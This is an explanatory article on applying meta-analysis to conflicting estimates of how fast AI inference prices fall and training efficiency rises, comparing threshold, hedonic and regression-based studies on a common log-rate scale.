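# Combining divergent estimates of AI cost declines and efficiency gains with meta-analysis

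## Why estimates of AI progress disagree and what meta-analysis does about it

Meta-analysis is a set of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies of the same question. It is best known in medicine, where researchers pool many small, conflicting trials of a drug into one estimate of its effect and report how much the trials disagree. Published estimates of how much cheaper or more efficient artificial intelligence (AI) gets each year differ widely, and the same methods apply to them.

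Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of individual AI models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that they fell about 7% a year. Adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale, prices fell about 40% a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at thirteenfold a year. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had found declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient vary about as widely, with error ranges in a collection by Epoch AI running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

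Some of this spread is statistical noise, and some comes from differences in the periods and data studied. Much of it arises because the studies measure different quantities that have similar names.

### Cheaper at the same capability

An AI model costs money to train and to run. Training is the computation, done before release, that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of text and other data. Inference is the computation that runs each time someone uses the finished model. Developers usually price inference in dollars per million tokens, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Studies of inference track those prices or the total bill for a set of tasks. Studies of training efficiency estimate how much less computing power a developer needs a year later to train a model of the same capability.

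Both kinds of study need a way to decide whether two models have "the same capability", and most use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, often the percentage of correct answers. A very common one is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a fall of more than 700-fold.

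METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, formally defines the cost of a target score. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score that system $A$ reaches when its user spends $x$ dollars. The cost is the smallest $x$ at which $s_A(x)$ reaches the target. It is defined only if the system can reach the target, so a study of this kind cannot measure the price of a score that no model has yet achieved.

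Estimates depend heavily on the choice of target. Roodman and Bye found faster declines on mathematics benchmarks (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games and puzzles (7- to 10-fold). A cheap new model may also match an old one on exam questions but be worse at other work, particularly if its developer trained it with the exam in mind. Zhu tested how much this could matter by dropping six benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but in one version of the calculation the estimated yearly price fall dropped from about 59% to about 32%, because removing the benchmarks changed the gaps between models.

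### Annual factors, log rates and halving times

Some authors report percentages, some report multiples, and others report the time a price takes to halve. The annual factor, $F$, is the number of times cheaper or more efficient something becomes in a year. An annual factor of 3, written 3×, means a task costs a third as much after one year. If a price falls by a fraction $p$ in a year, then $F = 1/(1-p)$, so a 40% fall gives 1/0.6, or about 1.7×, and a 90% fall gives 10×.

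The log rate, $r = \ln F$, is the natural logarithm of the annual factor $F$. For 3× a year, $r = \ln 3 = 1.10$. A cost that starts at $C$ and declines at a steady log rate $r$ is $Ce^{-rt}$ after $t$ years, so it halves when $rt = \ln 2 = 0.693$. The halving time is therefore $0.693/r$, which at 3× a year is 0.693/1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

Here are the price estimates again on all three scales.

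| Published result | Annual factor | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, posted prices of individual models | 1.07× | 0.07 | about 10 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 1.7× | 0.51 | 16 months |
| Roodman and Bye | 13× | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest decline | 9× | 2.20 | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest decline | 900× | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

Averages of such figures should use the log rates. The factors in the last two rows, 9 and 900, average about 455. An equally valid approach is to average the fractions of the price that remain after a year, 1/9 and 1/900, which gives a factor of only 18. The two results differ 25-fold, although they come from the same information. Averaging the log rates gives 90× either way. Logarithms also suit the data. When Epoch AI fitted trends to its prices, a straight line through the logarithms described them much better than one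 through the prices themselves.

Log rates add up from year to year, so annual factors multiply. Over three years, costs fall 64-fold at 4× a year and 1,000-fold at 10× a year, so two estimates that look fairly close lead to forecasts that differ about sixteenfold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. At 10× a year, the job would cost $500 after two years and $50 after three. At 4× a year, it would still cost about $780 after three years, which may well determine whether anyone uses the AI for it.

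Forecasts of AI capabilities depend on training efficiency in much the same way. A prominent model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra originally gave a median date of around 2050 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI repeats an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how quickly software improves.

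### Sampling error and the estimand

Every estimate in the table would have been somewhat different with another sample of models or test runs. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new data of the same kind. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points. It also compared 33 of its scores with those of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. The two sets differed by 2.9 points on average, with almost no tendency for either to be higher.

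A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated studies. When errors follow a bell curve, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Zhu's quality-adjusted log rate of 0.51 has an interval from 0.11 to 0.89, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 and means prices may have fallen by between 10% and 59% a year. This interval treats the set of benchmarks as fixed, so it doesn't include the effect of dropping the six suspect ones.

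More data reduces this kind of noise, but not differences in the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, such as the price per token of the cheapest model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu illustrates this with a hypothetical market in which three models arrive in sequence with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, each slightly cheaper than the last. Suppose they cost $10, $9.50 and $9. A customer who stays with the first model sees hardly any change in price. A customer who buys capability by the unit pays $10 per unit, then $4.75, then $2.25.

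The same thing happens in real markets. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied an online marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The quality-adjusted price fell by about 70% a year, while the posted prices of models that stayed on sale did not fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were larger and generated more text while working out an answer. These findings measure different things, so they do not contradict one another, and averaging them would be a mistake.

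Estimates can also differ when studies measure similar quantities. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch AI's. They counted all the tokens a model used on a benchmark, whereas Epoch AI compared prices per token. Their data began in April 2024 and so missed the earliest years. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### From typhoid to aspirin

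The problem of combining conflicting measurements is much older than AI. A history of meta-analysis in the James Lind Library, an archive on the testing of medical treatments, traces it to 18th- and 19th-century astronomers and mathematicians, who needed to reconcile observations by different people. George Biddell Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, described their methods in an 1861 textbook.

The statistician Karl Pearson knew that textbook, and in 1904 he appears to have been the first to apply such methods to data from separate clinical studies. He had records of soldiers across the British Empire, some of whom had volunteered for inoculation against typhoid. For each of five groups, he calculated the correlation between inoculation and escaping the disease. Harry Shannon's *A statistical note on Karl Pearson's 1904 meta-analysis*, in the James Lind Library, lists the correlations as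 0.37, 0.45, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.10, with a plain average of 0.23. Pearson remarked on their "extreme irregularity" and looked for reasons, suggesting that the volunteers might have been more cautious men who ran a lower risk anyway. He recommended an experiment that would inoculate only every second volunteer.

In the 1930s Ronald Fisher and William Cochran developed the approach for agricultural trials, where the effect of a fertilizer changes with the place and the year. The name came in 1976, when the education researcher Gene Glass defined meta-analysis as the "statistical analysis of a large collection of analysis results from individual studies". Education research had produced more findings than anyone could absorb by reading, and medicine soon had the same problem. A trial published in 1974 suggested that aspirin prevented repeat heart attacks but left room for doubt. Its investigators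 combined its results with those of later trials as they came in, and by 1980 little doubt remained. According to *Cannons and sparrows II*, a paper on the statistics of combining studies, the medical database PubMed holds one article from 1977 with "meta-analysis" in its title, and 17,205 from 2019.

### What it adds to an average

A plain average of Pearson's five correlations ignores how precise each one is. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. In the simplest case, the weight is proportional to one over the squared standard error, so halving a study's standard error quadruples its weight. Applied to Pearson's data, this rule gives a weighted mean of 0.23, almost exactly the plain average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.26. The interval is narrow, but none of the five correlations falls inside it.

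A meta-analysis also measures how much results disagree, which statisticians call heterogeneity. It compares the differences between the results with those that sampling error alone would produce. Shannon ran a test of this kind on Pearson's data, using the odds of escaping typhoid with and without inoculation. The ratio of those odds ranged from 1.1 in one group to 7.9 in another, far too wide a spread for chance, and Shannon gave no pooled figure. Among soldiers who caught typhoid, the survival results from different groups agreed within sampling error. Shannon combined these results and found that inoculation multiplied the odds of survival by 1.77.

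When studies disagree by more than chance, most readers want to know more than the average. *One Hundred Years of Research* (Glass, 2016) illustrates this with 30 comparisons of bilingual and English-only schooling. The average effect favored bilingual teaching by 0.18 on a standardized scale, but the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.86. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 58% of such comparisons would favor bilingual teaching and the rest would favor English only. A school choosing between the two needs to know that spread more than the average, as does someone predicting how fast the price of a new AI task will fall. A meta-analysis can supply a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value in a new comparable case. This interval is wider than the confidence interval for the mean whenever the true values differ between studies.

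Early critics complained that meta-analysis mixed apples and oranges, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck called it "mega-silliness". Glass replies that nobody can know in advance whether weaker studies mislead, so analysts should include them, check whether their results differ from those of well-controlled studies, and trust the well-controlled studies if they do. This approach works better for aspirin than for AI because aspirin had randomized trials to serve as the standard. Every estimate of pre-training efficiency that Epoch AI charted comes from observing models that companies had already chosen to build. Without a trustworthy subset to check the others against, analysts have to rely much more on sorting the estimates by what they measure before averaging any of them.

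## Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper to use

Most researchers who track AI prices use the threshold method, which follows the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. Others build a price index, which averages price changes across all models on sale, much as statistical agencies do for groceries or computers. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same market, mainly because they treat new models differently.

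Suppose a market has two models in January, a strong one at $8 per million tokens and a weak one at $2. In February both prices stay the same, but a rival releases a third model as capable as the strong one at $2. Under the threshold method, the price of strong performance has fallen from $8 to $2, or by 75%.

A matched-model index compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier and averages the ratios. Neither original model changed price, so the index does not change. The new model enters the comparison only in March, when it has a price from the previous month.

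A hedonic index uses regression to hold quality constant. The analyst fits

$$\ln p_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $p_{it}$ is the price of model $i$ in month $t$, $\theta_i$ is its capability, $\beta$ is the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The month effect $\delta_t$ is common to all models, and its movement is the price change at constant capability. It equals the change in the average log price minus $\beta$ times the change in average capability. Give the strong models a capability of 2 and the weak one a capability of 1. The regression then puts $\beta$ at 0.99. The cheap newcomer lowers the average log price by 0.23 and raises average capability by 0.17, which is worth another 0.17 in log price. The index falls by 0.40, or about 33%.

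So the same three price tags give a fall of 0%, 33% or 75%.

### The cheapest model that passes

Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an early threshold estimate in November 2024. According to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, he found that the price of models scoring above 43 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell about tenfold a year. The estimate covers only that benchmark and one rather low score.

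In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025), Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method more widely, to six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and user preference. On each benchmark they took the scores of well-known models as milestones. For each milestone, they listed the models that successively became the cheapest to match or beat it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price per million tokens. For GPT-3's score on MMLU, very close to Appenzeller's threshold, the fitted price falls about 12-fold a year. The two results probably share most of their data, since the cheapest models at nearly the same score are bound to be nearly the same models.

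Their best-known result tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku matched its score for 50 cents by March 2024, and the small model Phi 4 beat it for 12 cents by December 2024. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a decline of about 27-fold a year, because the line starts above the first price and ends below the last one.

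Each of these lines is fitted to between four and nine prices. The steepest in the published data is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where four models released over seven months cost $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The line through all four prices falls nearly 900-fold a year, the top of the published range, but only about 30-fold a year without the last price, again that of Phi 4. The same few models also recur across milestones. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were all recent, so it was less clear that they would persist.

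### From price per token to cost per answer

Price per token can mislead when models differ in how many tokens they use. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. They took the cheapest provider's prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and the token counts from Epoch AI. They had 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA Diamond and 21 prices from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

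They regressed the log cost on both the date and the benchmark score instead of fixing a single score, so the coefficient on the date gives the rate of decline at a constant score. The equation is close to a hedonic regression, but the sample includes only models that advanced the frontier in some way. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

With the filter applied, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The last figure has a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 32, so it is compatible with no progress. When every model is included, the three factors drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many of the extra models served other goals, such as speed, that their benchmarks don't measure. The filter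 itself also steepens the trend somewhat, because a later model is included only if it is cheaper or better than its predecessors.

Emberson and Roodman (2026) also priced whole answers in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the 13-fold figure in Roodman and Bye's summary. For five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at each point over about three years. They considered different models, as well as different reasoning settings and token budgets for the same model. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves $0.53^4$, or 7.9%, of the original cost after a year, a fall of about 13-fold. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to late 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

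The rate of decline varies around that average between benchmarks, and it slows as each score gets older. The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond in under 18 months equals more than 80-fold a year, which makes it a very favorable example. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they caution against taking the figures as exact.

The two teams that priced whole answers used different data and methods, but their estimates are fairly close. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for the AIME, 5.3× to 26×, easily includes the other team's estimate of 13×. The Gundlach interval for GPQA Diamond ends just below that estimate, at 11.5×.

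### How much of the fall is better technology

The price of using AI can fall because chips get cheaper, competition reduces profit margins, or models need less computation to do the same work. Forecasters of AI progress mostly care about the reduction in computation, since margins can only shrink so far.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by using open-weight models, which any company can run because their developers publish the weights. When many companies sell the same model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Costs for open models on the frontier fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME. The researchers then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. On the log scale, this means subtracting 0.36 from ln 4.6, or 1.53, which leaves 1.17 and corresponds to a 3.2-fold fall. The same adjustment gives 3.3-fold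 for the AIME. They conclude that better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data, made AI about three times cheaper to run each year.

Their hardware correction looks slightly too large. The source they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If a dollar buys 30% more computation, the same computation costs 1/1.3 as much, a fall of 23%. Using 23% raises the GPQA Diamond result from 3.2× to 3.5×.

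The choice of models matters more. Among all open models, including those behind the frontier, costs on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6× to 2.4×. After the hardware correction, the central estimate is 0.85×, which means costs rose. The threefold figure therefore describes record-setting open models, and the typical open model may have improved much less.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues shows the same pattern on a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They sorted open models into bands by score and tracked the lowest price in each band, which fell about 12-fold a year on average. They then ran a single regression on open models of middling to good quality, whether or not the models had set a price record, and controlled for score. In this regression, prices fell 3- to 4-fold a year. The same team, using the same set of prices, therefore found a log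 rate of about 2.5 with the first method and 1.1 to 1.4 with the second.

### Three lines through the same points

Estimates from the same data can differ a hundredfold depending on how analysts fit a trend to it. One analysis of costs on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, used three methods to fit the decline in the cost of reaching a given score.

| What the line minimizes | Halving time | Annual factor | Log rate |
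|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in log cost (ordinary least squares) | 2.43 months | 31× | 3.4 |
| Errors in both cost and date | 1.41 months | 365× | 5.9 |
| Errors in date | 1.03 months | 3,200× | 8.1 |

Ordinary least squares minimizes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, treating all the scatter as error in the cost. Its slope is $r s_y/s_x$, where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of date and log cost and $r$ is the correlation between them. Swapping the axes treats the scatter as error in the date, and the slope becomes $s_y/(r s_x)$. The first slope divided by the second is $r^2$, the share of the variation in log cost that the date explains. Here it is 1.03/2.43, or about 0.42. If the points lay exactly on a line, $r^2$ would be 1 and all the methods would agree.

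On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks with about two years of data, the same three approaches gave 33×, 65× and 146×. The implied $r^2$ is 0.70, so the estimates are closer together, but the highest is still more than four times the lowest.

Ordinary least squares is the best-justified method here. Companies announce their release dates, so the dates contain hardly any measurement error, and a reader who wants the typical cost at a given date needs the line that predicts cost from date. One objection is that release timing is partly luck, since a company could have released the same model some months earlier or later. Even so, Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues regressed log price on date, so of the three figures for Aider Polyglot, only 31× is comparable with theirs.

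### Averaging the whole market

Zhu built both kinds of index for text and code models sold through application programming interfaces, which let other software use a model. The data contain 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Because no benchmark covers every model on the market, Zhu estimated capability with a statistical model, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, that places 782 AI models on a single scale.

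Zhu's matched-model index falls 7% a year (a log rate of 0.07), while the hedonic index falls 40% a year (a log rate of 0.51). Because the premium for extra capability was shrinking, Zhu re-estimated the hedonic regression in overlapping 13-month windows and linked the latest movement from each window into one series.

The same split as in the three-model example explains the result. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability also rose, and the regression estimates that this gain was worth 0.58 a year, so the quality-adjusted log price fell by 0.51 a year. All of the decline came from new models that were better than existing ones but priced about the same. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, two months with important releases. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

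Zhu's capability scores are estimates, and random error in an explanatory variable usually pulls its coefficient toward zero, so the regression understates the effect of rising quality. Zhu's main method, chosen in advance, has this bias. A standard correction raises the rate to 0.75, and ignoring the measurement error gives 0.89. Leaving out the six benchmarks with signs of contamination lowers all three results to between 0.34 and 0.38. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, so 0.34 to 0.89 is a fairer summary than 0.51 alone.

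The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included one more month of prices and reported a hedonic rate of 0.73 and a matched-model rate of 0.10. Zhu had taken every earlier month's prices from archived web pages but collected August's from live ones, where 286 of July's 295 listings were missing. The two rates imply that the hedonic index dropped by about a third in that month, yet the median change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both months. Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source and ended the main period in July. This correction was reasonable, but Zhu made it after seeing the August result, and it overrode a rule set in advance.

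Whatever the end date, the index misses any private discounts because it uses list prices, and it gives a model that hardly anyone buys the same weight as a popular one.

Other researchers who studied the wider market also found slower declines than the threshold studies did. According to Zhu, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is a log rate of 0.88 a year, or a 2.4× decline a year. The index covers more than text and code, and its weights are based on an assumed pattern of demand. In Zhang and colleagues' study of an online marketplace, quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year, a log rate of 1.20.

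Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into tiers without adjusting for quality. Du found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, with almost no trend among flagships. But the tiers are defined by price, with economy models being those below 50 cents per million input tokens. When the price of a given capability drops from $30 to 10 cents, that capability moves from the top tier to the bottom one, and the trends within tiers miss most of the drop. Du's figures therefore describe the price of each class of product and are a poor guide to the price of a given level of performance.

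Here are the main results on the log scale, with confidence intervals where the researchers reported them.

| Study | Period | What it holds constant | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | to late 2024 | one MMLU score | 10× | 2.30 |
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | Mar 2023 to Oct 2024 | benchmark score, per token | 9× | 2.20 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's GPQA score | Mar 2023 to Dec 2024 | benchmark score, per token | 40× | 3.69 |
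| Epoch AI, fastest milestone | May to Dec 2024 | benchmark score, per token | 900× | 6.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | score, cost of whole benchmark | 5.3× | 1.67 (90%: 0.90 to 2.45) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | same | same | 11.7× | 2.46 (90%: 1.66 to 3.25) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | same | same | 4.7× | 1.54 (90%: −0.39 to 3.47) |
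| Gundlach and colleagues, open models on GPQA Diamond | same | same, and hardware prices | 3.2× | 1.17 (90%: 0.43 to 1.91) |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | score, cost per question | 13× | 2.56 |
| Zhu, matched-model index | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | the individual product | 1.07× | 0.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | same | capability, per token | 1.7× | 0.51 (95%: 0.11 to 0.89) |
| OECD index | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | model quality | 2.4× | 0.88 |
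| Zhang and colleagues | not comparable month by month | model quality | 3.3× | 1.20 |
| Du, economy tier | 2020 to 2026 | price tier only | 1.9× | 0.63 |

### Why the cheapest model and the market average disagree

The largest gap between recent studies is between Emberson and Roodman's estimate that AI gets 13× cheaper per year and Zhu's estimate of 1.7×. Over two years, the first rate makes a task about 170 times cheaper and the second about three times cheaper.

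Zhu regards the threshold studies as measurements of an efficiency frontier. Government statisticians need something broader, because they use price indices to separate changes in spending into changes in price and changes in quantity. People buy AI of every quality, often from providers that are not the cheapest, so the index has to cover all of these purchases. A company deciding when AI can take over a particular job needs to know the price of the cheapest adequate model, and most of the models in an average are irrelevant to that decision.

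The difference between cheapest and average prices explains less of the gap than one might expect. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell at a log rate of 0.46, slightly slower than the hedonic index. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell at 0.84, or 2.3× a year. Both rates are far below 13×, even though the number of models above the median threshold grew from 14 to 268, which gave buyers far more chances to find a low price.

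Weighting models by popularity may matter more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu compared a hedonic index that counted every model equally with one that weighted them by the tokens customers used. The equal-weighted index fell at a log rate of 1.94, or 7× a year, and the usage-weighted index at 3.07, or about 22×. Both intervals are wide and include Emberson and Roodman's 2.56. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that an average weighted by use might be much closer to the threshold results.

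The periods also differ. Emberson and Roodman's data start in 2023, while Zhu's main period starts in 2025, and the index was flat for the last seven months of that period. Finally, Zhu's main index measures the price of tokens, while Emberson and Roodman measure the price of answers. If a new model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, the answer costs a tenth as much.

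Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed work by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it needed for a fixed set of tasks. The three versions of this index gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and every interval included zero. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu therefore says that this index cannot test their result, and that a proper test would need monthly token counts.

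## Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient

AI training becomes more efficient when developers can reach the same capability with less computation, or compute. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform.

Prices for using AI can fall without training becoming more efficient, for example when chips get cheaper. Developers can also train a small model for unusually long, which uses more training compute but makes each later answer cheaper. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that price declines and training efficiency gains are different things, though some estimates of both happen to be near 3× a year.

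To measure training efficiency from existing models, analysts need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, so analysts must estimate it. The available figures mostly cover pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Much less is public about post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

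### Lines through the cheapest training runs

The simplest approach applies the threshold method to compute instead of price. In *Measuring the algorithmic efficiency of neural networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used it for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, an efficiency gain of 2.9× a year, and 5.4 months at 84%, or 4.7× a year. At 88%, about the level of the best models of the time, it was 0.67 months, which would mean a gain of almost 250,000× a year. Trends fitted this close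 to the frontier can depend on a few models released within a short time.

Aaron Scher encountered the same problem with language models in December 2025. Scher combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and applied the threshold method at a dozen scores. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher also took an average of the log rates, weighted by judgment, which came to nearly 60× a year.

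The 30,000× line starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. The two companies had trained their models differently, but the difference appears on the line as progress over time. Even without Grok 3, the line falls about 3,000-fold a year.

Scher's overall judgment was that the compute developers need to repeat something others have already achieved falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI includes this figure in its collection of estimates. Latecomers can train on the earlier model's output, and they know that the goal is reachable. A company at the frontier has neither advantage, so its own efficiency may improve more slowly.

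### Statistical models of all the data

The other approach uses every model for which data exist, including those that set no record. The analyst chooses an equation that links capability to compute and time, fits it to the data and calculates the yearly gain from the result. This uses more information than a few lines on a graph, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship.

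The best-known estimate of this type comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and eight colleagues published in 2024. They studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives a simplified version of their equation, in which only the amount of training data $D$ matters:

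$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $Y$ is the year of release, and $B$ and $Y_0$ are constants. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much extra data helps, and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ measures how much the log loss falls each year if the amount of data stays the same. A developer can therefore match last year's loss while cutting $\ln D$ by $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, which is the log rate of progress. The full equation has a similar term for model size.

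The 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year, which most later authors round to 3×. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The study covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Figures of that age are still in use, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study.

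The interval is wide partly because newer models generally use both more compute and better software, so a regression can hardly separate the two effects. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them by studying families of models. When a developer trains several sizes of a model with the same recipe, the models use the same software with different amounts of compute.

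They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its software. Three families of Llama models from the company Meta gave an average $k$ of 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they could calculate $b$ for every other model with a compute estimate. Among models at the frontier of capability, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Holding capability constant, $\ln F$ can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year, which is about 6×.

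This result relies on twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried other methods on largely the same data. An ordinary least squares regression on both compute and release date gave 20× a year. It attributed less of the improvement to compute, with an implied $k$ of about 0.12, and more to time. Estimating $k$ from all models at once, ignoring dates, gave 2.7× a year. That figure is probably too low, because it attributes gains from better software to compute. Lines fitted to the models trained with the least compute in each of ten narrow capability bands gave between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The 6× and 20× estimates therefore come from much the same data, and the choice between them depends on how much of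 the improvement one attributes to compute and how much to software.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as their measure of capability. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. They assumed that its growth rate $g_Y$ depends on the growth rates of compute, $g_C$, and of software efficiency, $g_A$:

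$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \quad\text{so}\quad g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C.$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that $\gamma$ is about 0.45, meaning that ten times the compute allows tasks about 2.8 times as long. The log rate of software progress is then 1.27, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI lists this as 3×. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, this one includes some gains from post-training, but Whitfill and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate and warn that the two families may not represent others.

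Epoch AI's collection gives the following figures for these studies.

| Study | Method | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | statistical model of loss | 3× | 95%: 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | model families | 6× | 95%: 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative | ordinary least squares | 20× | 95%: 7× to 40× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | time horizon | 3× | 95%: 2× to 40× |
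| Scher, 2025 | lines, then overall judgment | 20× | 80%: 2× to 200× |

### When some laboratories have better software

In the 2024 study, software quality depends only on the date, so two models from the same month have equally good software, even if one comes from a leading company and the other from a university. Whitfill objects that this assumption is plainly false and can bias the result in either direction.

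If laboratories with better software also train on more data, the estimated effect of data will include the effect of better software, because the regression measures only the data. This makes $\beta$ too large and $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$ too small, so the regression underestimates progress. If laboratories with better software use less data, it overestimates progress. Both patterns are plausible. A company with skilled engineers may be good at collecting data as well as designing models, but a company that is already ahead has less need to spend money on more data.

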